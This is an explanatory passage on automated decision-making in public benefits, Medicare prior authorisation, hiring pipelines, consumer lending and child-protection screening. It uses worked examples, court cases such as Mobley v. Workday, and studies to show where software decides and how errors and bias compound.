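Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, shows how a faulty analysis can lead directly to a demand for money. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

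Suppose a man earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when he claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging his $26,000 annual pay over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the averaged figures entitle him to only $200 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that he was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, or $5,200 in total, although he owes nothing.

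Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. It tends to fail for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Recipients could correct the figure by supplying pay slips or bank records, sometimes from several years earlier. If they didn't, the average could remain in use. Previously, staff had often asked employers for the missing details. The scheme moved the work of gathering evidence and the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. A stage profile that rated acquisition as partly manual would be accurate but misleading unless the map also showed that the recipient did the work.

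In the automated phase, analysis was automatic, and so was action implementation for many debts. Decision selection was at level 7 or higher when the software calculated a debt from averaged income without an employee's approval. The government raised debts this way against hundreds of thousands of people. In a 2019 court case, it conceded that averaged income alone could not establish the debt in question. It later refunded money and settled a class action. In 2023, a royal commission, which is a formal public inquiry, condemned the scheme.

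Asking an employee to click "send" would have done little to stop these errors, because the averaged income looked like an ordinary figure on the screen. To catch them, the employee would have needed to see the actual pay for each fortnight before sending the notice.

### Automating approvals only

A common compromise is to let software approve claims and leave every denial to a person. Cigna says PxDx works this way, with the software paying matching claims and directors signing the rest. With this compromise, most people get a quick answer, nobody loses money through software alone, and reviewers can focus on the cases where a mistake would hurt the claimant most.

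Wrong approvals then receive no human check unless the office reviews a sample of its approvals. Wrong approvals cost public money in a benefits office, and in medicine they may lead to treatment that doesn't help the patient.

People whose claims the software does not approve may also get a hurried review. Suppose an office gets 100,000 claims, software approves 90,000, and five reviewers spend 120 hours each on the remaining 10,000. The reviewers have 216 seconds per file. If the office tightens the rules so that the software approves only 80,000, the time falls to 108 seconds, even though a person must still decide every denial.

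Unequal approval rates can also lead to unequal denial rates, even when reviewers treat everyone alike. If the software approves 95% of claims from one group and 80% from another, and reviewers deny 30% of the remaining claims in each group, the denial rates are 1.5% and 6%. The second group also waits longer on average. An audit of the reviewers alone would show no difference between the groups.

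Reviewers may also treat a claim's arrival on their screen as a sign that something is wrong with it. The office could test this by mixing in claims the software would have approved, without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers deny many of those too, they are treating the lack of automatic approval as a recommendation to deny.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Since 1 January 2026, the US government has been testing private technology companies as reviewers in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model requires prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, for selected services, including steroid injections in the spine and a type of knee surgery, in six states. One company handles the requests in each state. The test is due to last six years.

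The companies may use AI to compare a request with Medicare's coverage rules. But Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that a recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician, and Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a clinician must review every denial. Analysis can therefore be highly automated, while decision selection for denials should go no higher than level 4. Signing a denial is a deliberate act, but the clinician will catch errors only if she has the medical records and enough time to read them. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that a signature is enough, because busy clinicians often defer to AI.

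A provider can also skip prior authorisation and have the company review the claim after treatment but before payment. A denial then leaves somebody with an unpaid bill, as a PxDx denial could. A refused prior authorisation may prevent or delay the treatment itself.

The companies earn a share of the savings. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, calculates their payments by taking a regional benchmark for each service and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. A company may receive a payment for each pre-payment review that ends in a denial. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, puts the share at up to 25% of the savings from each denial. It also quotes a warning from the agency's actuary that companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

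CMS disagrees and believes the scheme rewards companies for getting the decision right the first time (DLA Piper, 2026). It says it will monitor denials and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the programme. A company also loses its payment for a case when the patient wins an appeal.

That last safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $200 for a denial and nothing for an approval. If 5% of wrongly denied patients appeal and 90% of those win, the company still earns an average of $191 per wrong denial. Payment cuts for poor quality could remove the advantage, but only if CMS finds the wrong denials that nobody appealed.

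Use of the selected services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the programme launched. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other selected services by 19.5%, or about 16% overall. TechTarget reports no significant change in services that did not yet need authorisation, which strengthens the case that the programme caused the fall.

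The study can't show how much of the lost care was wasteful, as Neprash acknowledged. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the comparison states had no matching programme run by people alone. Denials, delays and doctors who stopped requesting approval may each explain part of the fall in care.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says these records describe widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. EFF says companies missed the 72-hour target for answering requests. EFF is an opponent in court, but the government's own letters support part of its account. Hanson reports that between January and March CMS confronted four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and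 questionable patterns of denials. These records cover a rushed launch and may not describe later performance.

Counting only final denials would miss some of the harm. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state with severe back pain, who received a denial three weeks after his provider prescribed an injection. Approval took another four weeks, so a table of final outcomes would count his case as an approval and omit the seven-week wait.

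A request can also end in dismissal, which CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) treats as a separate decision from approval or denial. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for the number of dismissals and the main reasons for them, as well as waiting times and the appeal rate, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). An investigator should also ask who reviews dismissals, since a rule about signing denials may not cover them.

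KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest financial impact in the first year because the selected services make up a small share of spending. Congress could also repeal the programme following a determination by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

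### Why appeal results mislead

Offices and their critics both use appeals to judge automated denials. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee told Cigna that the high rate of successful PxDx appeals suggested patients were paying for care their plans should have covered. That may be true, but as in the nH Predict lawsuit, the reversal rate covers only the people who appealed. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected appeals against just 5% of PxDx denials.

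Two different offices can report the same appeal results. Each office below issues 10,000 denials, and its appeal reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of wrong denials appealed | 20% | 5% |
| Share of correct denials appealed | 1.25% | 5% |
| Total appeals | 500 | 500 |
| Reversals | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |

In office A, people who were wrongly denied are much more likely to appeal, so the 80% reversal rate greatly overstates the error rate, which is 20%. In office B, people appeal at the same rate whether or not the denial was right, so the reversal rate matches the error rate. Nobody could tell the two offices apart by looking only at their appeal records.

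Real appeals are even harder to interpret. A reversal may result from a new document rather than a mistake in the original review. Cigna says doctors can also resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and receive payment automatically, and a count of appeals might omit those corrections. A low reversal rate can also be misleading if the appeal reviewer applies the same faulty rule, as van Terheyden's first appeal suggests.

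An office can learn more by having reviewers with the full records check a random sample of unappealed denials. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 17 errors in office A and 80 in office B. The office should reverse these errors without waiting for an appeal.

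## A hiring pipeline worked through gate by gate

An imaginary company advertises one customer-service job and receives 1,000 applications. Knockout questions, which end an application if the answer fails a fixed requirement, remove 300 people. Software reads and ranks the remaining 700 CVs, and a recruiter opens the top 50. She invites 20 of those applicants to take an online test, and software passes the ten with the highest scores, who go on to an interview. The company shortlists three and offers the job to one.

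By the time the interviews begin, 990 applicants have been rejected. Nobody opened 950 of their applications (300 + 650), or 96%. The recruiter rejected 30 applicants after reading their CVs, and the test removed ten more whose CVs she had liked. A person therefore made only 3% of the 990 rejections. The company could still truthfully say that a recruiter had read the CV of everyone who got an interview.

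### Advert delivery and sourcing

The first gate comes before anyone applies. The company sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach, and an advertising platform's software chooses which of them see the advert. This is automated acquisition. For someone who would have applied but never saw the advert, it is also decision selection at level 10, because the company sees only totals, such as views and clicks, and cannot look up who missed it.

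In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different kinds of job and set the same target audience for each. Facebook showed the adverts to audiences that differed markedly by sex and race. That result is old, so an employer can't assume that today's platforms still do this or that they have fixed it. If the platform provides a breakdown, the employer can compare the people who saw its advert with the audience it asked for.

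Sourcing means looking for suitable people who haven't applied for the job. Workday's software handles applications for many employers, and its Fetch feature finds past applicants and shows them to recruiters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Acquisition is automatic. Decision selection is at level 3 if the recruiter chooses whom to contact from a short list. A past applicant whom the software leaves off the list never learns that she missed an invitation, and the employer doesn't count her as rejected.

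### Knockout questions

An employer might use a knockout question to check whether an applicant can work weekends or has a particular licence. The software compares the answer with the employer's requirement and closes the application if they don't match. Like the form check in the benefits office, this gate needs two entries on the map. It is automated information acquisition for the pipeline and a complete decision for the applicant, at level 8 if the recruiter can look up the 300 rejected applications and level 10 if she can't.

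The software adds little judgement here, so the quality of this gate depends mostly on the rule. Asking about a licence that the law requires is easy to defend, but requiring five years' experience removes someone with four years and ten months whom a recruiter might have wanted to interview. The rule can also be unlawful. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had set its application software to reject people above certain ages, and the company settled in 2023.

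Jill Hughes, one of the people suing Workday, says she submitted hundreds of unsuccessful applications. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she was told in some of the replies that she didn't meet the minimum requirements when she did. If she is right, the mistake could be in the wording of a question, in her answer or in the way software read her CV. An employer that keeps only the result, "requirement not met", can't find out which.

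### CV parsing

Parsing turns a CV into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. Copying what the CV contains is acquisition, and inferring a skill that the applicant didn't name is analysis. Software usually does both automatically.

This step rejects nobody, but errors in the extracted fields carry into every later step that uses them. If the software reads "2019–present" as a job that ended in 2019, the ranking step will treat the applicant as someone who has been out of work for years. The recruiter can catch the mistake when she opens the original CV, which she does for 50 of the 700 applicants. An easier check is to show applicants the extracted fields and let them correct errors before they submit.

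Software may also fail to read a CV. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advert and the application and reports how well they match. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists the tool's possible results as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score". The last two give no information about the applicant's skills. If a recruiter looks only at people marked "strong" or "good", they will overlook applicants whose files the software couldn't read, along with the poor matches.

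### Ranking

Scoring each CV for its match automates information analysis, and sorting the CVs by score automates information acquisition. As on the housing list, sorting also automates decision selection, because the recruiter stops after 50 CVs. That selection is at level 8 if she can look up the remaining CVs. She often sees a score or label beside each CV.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested how large language models screen CVs. As *BiasLab* (2026) summarises their results, the models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases, and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with White men. The test doesn't show how often employers' rankings have this bias, but an employer that uses such a model to rank candidates has good reason to check.

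An average difference in scores is a poor measure for that check. Suppose the applicants ranked 30th to 80th are all within two points of each other, and the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs. A name that lowers someone's score by two points can then move her from 30th place to 80th, so her CV goes unread. The same two points would make no difference to someone ranked 600th. The employer should rerun the ranking with the names changed and count how many people move into or out of the top 50.

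### Online tests

In an online test, software collects the answers (acquisition) and turns them into a score (analysis). Advancing the ten highest scorers is decision selection, at level 8 if the recruiter can look up the others. She usually sees the scores but not the answers. In the imaginary company, her decisions are overruled at this gate because ten people she chose are eliminated.

Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff in the Workday case, alleges that the personality tests he had to take were likely to reveal mental health conditions, and that people who, like him, have depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) treated this as plausible without deciding whether it was true.

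An employer can defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do the job better. But like the benefits office with its unopened files, the employer knows how well people do the job only for those it selected, in this example one of 20 test-takers. To check the pass mark, it would need job results from many vacancies and would have to hire some people with lower scores.

### AI-led interviews

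Interview software can ask the questions, judge the answers or do both. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which applicants submit their answers online without meeting an interviewer, and reports that employers now widely use algorithms to assess those answers. Asking and recording belong to acquisition, while assessing belongs to analysis. An employer that reports only that it uses "AI interviews" could have automated acquisition, analysis or both.

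In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI that asked the questions and left the assessment to people. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, on 48 postings for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm received 70,884 applications. After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 67,056 applicants were randomised and that the main comparison uses the 53,660 assigned directly to the AI or to a human.

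In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire. The AI interview group therefore had automatic acquisition at this gate, but human evaluation and decisions.

AI interviews did better than human interviews, which professional recruiters had not expected. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%. These are relative increases, so 100 offers after human interviews would correspond to 112 after the same number of AI interviews. The retention figure counts everyone still in the job after 30 days as a share of all applicants. Job starts rose by almost the same proportion, so the share of new starters who stayed hardly changed.

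eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from an AI interview as from a human one. Automating acquisition had slowed the human analysis. Part of the gain may have come from this closer reading. If so, an employer that adopted the AI interviewer and then rushed its recruiters might lose that part.

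Applicants rated the AI as less natural than a human, yet nearly four in five of those with a choice picked it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that other studies of highly automated interviews found differences in how fair applicants thought the process was and how much control they felt they had. The review also notes that an AI interviewer can speak fluently while asking irrelevant questions or rewarding a way of talking unrelated to the job. Customer service work consists mainly of talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to jobs such as accounting.

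If each posting had a fixed number of places, some of the extra offers in the AI group may have replaced offers in the human group, in which case a firm that switched every interview to AI would gain less than 12%. The experiment also can't show whether the initial screen removed the right people, because random assignment came after it.

### Choosing from an AI's recommendations

A 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and three colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, had nearly the opposite profile. The AI recommended candidates and people chose, which puts decision selection at level 4. The experiment compared people's choices on their own with their choices after seeing recommendations from an AI that favoured candidates of a particular race.

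Without the AI, participants selected candidates from the different racial groups at equal rates. With it, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time in the most extreme case, according to *BiasLab*. A reviewer who shows no racial preference when choosing alone may therefore do little to protect applicants from a biased AI. A company that tests its recruiters without the software could wrongly conclude that they will be unbiased when they use it.

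The difference between the two experiments doesn't prove that automating acquisition is safe and recommending candidates is dangerous, because Wilson and colleagues studied a racially biased AI, whereas Jabarian and Henkel studied a working commercial interviewer and real jobs. An AI interviewer could also disadvantage a group, for example by misunderstanding an accent and recording the wrong answer. The recruiter could then check the recording, but with a bare recommendation she would have to reassess the candidate from the beginning.

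In the imaginary company, the recruiter is closest to Wilson's participants when she reads the top 50 CVs with labels beside them. If the label "strong" works as an instruction to invite the candidate, that step is at level 4. If she sees the CVs without labels and in random order, it is at level 1.

The same label can also influence several gates. If it stays on the file, the recruiter sees it again when she shortlists three people from the ten interviews, and the hiring manager sees it when he chooses one of the three. An error in the original ranking could then count against an applicant at three gates. The company can avoid this by hiding the label before the recruiter makes her shortlist.

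### Offers and rejection emails

The manager's choice of one person from three, the gate most people picture when they think of hiring, accounts for two of the company's 999 rejections. The interviews account for seven more. People made another 30 elsewhere in the pipeline, for a total of 39, and software made the remaining 960.

Sending the rejection emails is action implementation, and it is usually automatic. All 999 rejected applicants may get the same text, even though some failed a knockout question and others met the manager. They then have only indirect evidence of how the company rejected them, such as the time of the email. Mobley applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50.

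A rejection within an hour, in the middle of the night, strongly suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show which gate stopped the applicant. Either a knockout rule written by the employer or a score from an AI model could have triggered the email. In other cases, a recruiter may have made the decision in the afternoon, and the system sent the email that night in a batch. The company could remove the doubt by identifying the gate in the email, for example with "you answered that you cannot work weekends" or "we did not open your application".

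### Ratios that multiply

Employers often test for discrimination by comparing selection rates, the share of each group that gets through a gate. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US federal guidelines, if a group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence that the procedure disadvantages the group.

In the example below, 1,000 applicants from each of two groups enter a pipeline with three gates. At each gate, group B's selection rate is 0.85 times group A's.

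| Gate | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | 800 (80%) | 680 (68%) | 0.85 |
| Ranking | 400 (50% of 800) | 289 (42.5% of 680) | 0.85 |
| Interview | 100 (25% of 400) | 61 (21.25% of 289) | 0.85 |
| Whole pipeline | 10% of applicants | 6.1% of applicants | 0.61 |

The pipeline fails the four-fifths rule even though each gate passes it, because the ratios multiply: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61. Two such gates would also fail, at 0.72. For three equal gates to pass together, each needs a ratio of about 0.93. If each tool came from a different supplier, every supplier could show that its own product passed. An audit of a single tool, such as the one New York City requires, would not reveal the combined effect.

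The overall ratio can also hide problems at individual gates. If a knockout question has a ratio of 0.70 and the interviews have a ratio of 1.25, the overall ratio is 0.875 and the pipeline passes. The question still removes far more of group B, and the people it removed gain nothing from the interviewers' later preference for their group. An employer therefore needs the ratio at each gate as well as the overall ratio.

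Neither figure covers people who never applied. If the advert reached group B less often, the table doesn't show that loss, because it happened before the stage in the first row.

The ratio is unreliable when few people reach a gate. Suppose the company interviews five people from each group and shortlists two from group A and one from group B. The ratio is 0.5, but one more person from group B would have made it 1. Combining vacancies gives larger numbers, but the combined ratio can be misleading when the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose one job accepts 10% of applicants from both groups and another accepts 50% of both. If 900 of 1,000 applicants from group A choose the second job and 900 of 1,000 from group B choose the first, the combined rates are 46% and 14%, a ratio of 0.30, although each job treats the groups equally. The employer should calculate the ratio within each type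 of job before combining the results.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley's lawsuit concerns the same problem on a large scale, because one supplier's software can operate gates at thousands of employers. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and, he says, got none of them. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage people like him.

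His complaint described software that can "make hiring decisions" and quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The plaintiffs argue that the tools learn from past hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that its tools make no hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the software assesses only qualifications. In effect, it says that it supplies analysis and employers perform decision selection.

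In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She also rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Mobley could therefore continue with his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a group, whether intentionally or not.

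The judge said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's supplier takes no part in the decision. She contrasted this with software that recommends some candidates and rejects others, as Workday's allegedly does. By that reasoning, a knockout rule chosen entirely by the employer would not make the supplier an agent, but a ranking by the supplier's own model could.

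Workday argued that its AI could not reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. In May 2025, the judge answered that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. She said that even a "low" result from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying a recommendation if the employer saw it, but left open whether "good" or "fair" would too.

That order gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, which people can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and then either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday stated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform in that period, but only some of those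 applications meet the criteria for the collective action.

Several rulings in 2026 went largely against Workday. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal. In June, she let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held Workday would be responsible for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers were also liable.

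In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the judge to let claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability proceed as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, those people could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

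In its November filings, Workday relies largely on differences between pipelines. The filings concern three features: Fetch, Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Workday says that two different companies built the features, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. This objection is serious because a person who failed an employer's knockout question before any AI feature ran has no complaint about the AI, even if the rejection came through Workday.

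Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. When 990 of 1,000 applicants don't reach an interview, almost anyone will report those outcomes from both kinds of employer, even if one kind uses a biased ranking. A useful test would compare selection rates by age at employers with and without the features. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't contain it, so the plaintiffs haven't made that comparison either.

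Some of the missing data may be recoverable. At an earlier hearing, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. The judge suggested using graduation years to estimate age. But the plaintiffs can't get Workday's own bias-testing data, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

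### The completed profile

The table gives the full profile of the imaginary company's pipeline. Numbers are levels of decision selection.

| Gate or step | People | Stage and level | Who sees what | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert delivery | Audience → viewers | Acquisition automatic; decision 10 for people not shown the advert | Company sees totals | Target audience, budget, views by group |
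| Sourcing | Past applicants → suggestions | Acquisition automatic; decision 3 | Recruiter sees the people suggested | Search terms, people suggested, people contacted |
| Knockout questions | 1,000 → 700 | Acquisition automatic; decision 8 | Recruiter can look up the 300 | Wording, answers, author of each rule |
| CV parsing | 700 → 700 | Acquisition and analysis automatic | Ranking software uses the fields, not the original CV | Original CV, extracted fields, corrections |
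| Ranking | 700 → 50 | Acquisition and analysis automatic; decision 8 | Recruiter sees the top 50 | Score, label, rank, model version |
| CV review | 50 → 20 | Analysis assisted; decision 4 | Recruiter sees CVs and labels | Time opened, choice, reason |
| Online test | 20 → 10 | Acquisition and analysis automatic; decision 8 | Recruiter sees scores | Answers, scores, pass mark, adjustments for disability |
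| AI-led interview | 10 → 10 | Acquisition automatic | Recruiter sees recordings and notes | Questions, recording, faults, people who gave up |
| Shortlist | 10 → 3 | Analysis manual; decision 1 | Recruiter sees interviews and test scores | Ratings, reasons |
| Offer | 3 → 1 | Analysis manual; decision 1 | Manager meets three people | Reasons, offer, reply |
| Rejection emails | 999 | Action implementation automatic | Applicants see a standard text | Time sent, gate where the application ended |

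The company also needs a record of which AI features were on for each vacancy and when, since an administrator may later change the settings. Without that record, it might be unable to establish whether the AI scored a particular person at all, which is the question now before the court in California.

Calculating selection ratios requires data on age, sex, race and disability, which many applicants prefer not to give. The company can make answering optional, store the data apart from the applications, and keep it from recruiters and the ranking software. It should report how many people declined to answer, because the ratios cover only those who answered.

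Some of these records are stored on the supplier's computers. Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, so an employer can't expect it to monitor the whole pipeline. The employer's contract should let it export every score and setting in a form it can analyse, and should require the supplier to share test results. Outsiders may otherwise never see those results, as the ruling on Workday's bias tests shows.

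A small employer that can't keep full records should start with three facts about each application: the gate where it ended, whether a person had opened it by then, and who or what set the rule that stopped it. The first two are enough to calculate that 950 of 990 people were eliminated before anyone opened their applications. A rejected applicant can use the third to decide whether to question the employer's requirement or the supplier's model.

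## How stage profiles differ between sectors

In the imaginary company's hiring pipeline, software rejected most applicants before anyone opened their files, and people made the final choices. Other sectors divide the work differently. A consumer loan may go from application to payment without human involvement, whereas a child protection worker sees a score and then decides for herself. Hospital software raises alerts that staff may ignore, and one device for diabetic eye screening gives a result without a clinician reading the image.

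### Consumer credit

Upstart, an American company, supplies lending software to more than 100 banks and credit unions. It says that more than 90% of loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart" (Upstart, 2026). For those loans, acquisition, analysis and action implementation are automatic, and decision selection is at level 7 or higher. People handle the exceptions, such as an applicant whose stated income doesn't match her bank records.

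The 90% figure counts loans, so it leaves out applicants who didn't get one. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 get loans, 270 of them without human help. The 700 refusals could all have been automatic, or a person could have examined each one, so the share of applications that nobody examined could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. The words "by Upstart" also don't rule out review by a bank's own staff.

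Lenders can automate the decision partly because they can state the cost of their own errors in money. If refusing a good borrower costs the lender $1,500 in lost interest and lending to someone who defaults costs $6,000, the threshold formula for bail and benefits gives 1,500/7,500, or 20%. The lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is higher than that. Once the lender adopts this rule, the risk estimate determines the decision on each application. The calculation ignores what a refusal costs the applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

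Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* claims that its model approves 41% more applicants than a traditional model, at annual rates 33% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, gave it seven inputs and trained it on loans made through its own platform, so the comparison doesn't show how Upstart would perform against a real bank's procedures. It is also impossible to observe whether the people Upstart refused would have repaid.

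### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of suspected child neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines county records on everyone named in the report. For each child, it estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, as a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

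For some households, the screener sees a label instead of a number, and the investigator never sees the score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a "high-risk protocol" for scores of 18 or more when a child under 16 lives in the home. The software then selects an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override it. Under a "low-risk protocol", the software selects no investigation if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Decision selection is at level 4 under either protocol and at level 1 when the screener sees only a number.

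Published override rates for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool come mainly from its first two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, an override rate of 34%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% agreement between December 2016 and November 2018, an override rate of 39%. The county's 2024 review cites an earlier estimate of about a quarter. The three figures cover different periods, and the researchers may have counted cases differently. All describe the original model, which the county replaced in November 2018.

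A software fault made it possible to check whether some of those overrides were justified. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so screeners saw incorrect scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones they visited, compared with 15% of the rest. The screeners had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

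They were less successful when the tool exaggerated the risk. Staff still investigated 57% of the cases that were wrongly given the mandatory flag, though some may have deserved investigation for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners could hear the allegations and open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might not do as well.

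Evaluations of the tool's effect on racial disparities seem to conflict. Before the tool's introduction, staff investigated reports involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) estimate in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest scores, where the default usually applies. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, two of the three researchers belonged to the team that developed the tool, so independent evidence matters.

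Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that racial differences in investigations generally narrowed under the updated model, but they could not separate its effect from those of policy changes and the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, home removals within 180 days fell by about a third among the reports that screeners chose to investigate, but they fell by a similar amount after abuse reports, where the score played no part in screening.

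Critics compare the tool with the people who use it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises research in which the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions. The Pulitzer Center reports that the tool on its own would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to act alone.

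Both findings can be true. Screeners may treat families more equally with the tool than they did without it, even if the tool alone would treat families less equally than screeners did in either case. If so, the improvement depends on people continuing to override the tool, and the county could lose it by automating the decision.

Letting supervisors override the tool doesn't answer every objection to it. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that the tool's design choices can work as policy decisions. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses data for human rights work, reports concerns at the ACLU and the US Department of Justice that the tool was permanently flagging parents with disabilities. A supervisor can override the score for one call, but the same records will raise the family's score on the next call.

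The strongest evidence that a risk score can help children comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills randomized child protection staff's access to one. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. The trial can't settle the dispute over race in Allegheny, however, because the Colorado tool gave information without Allegheny's default, and Black children made up only 4% of those involved with the agency.

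### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes the hospital's threshold. The model automates acquisition and analysis. If the alert only reports the risk, decision selection is at level 1, and action implementation is manual because staff examine and treat the patient.

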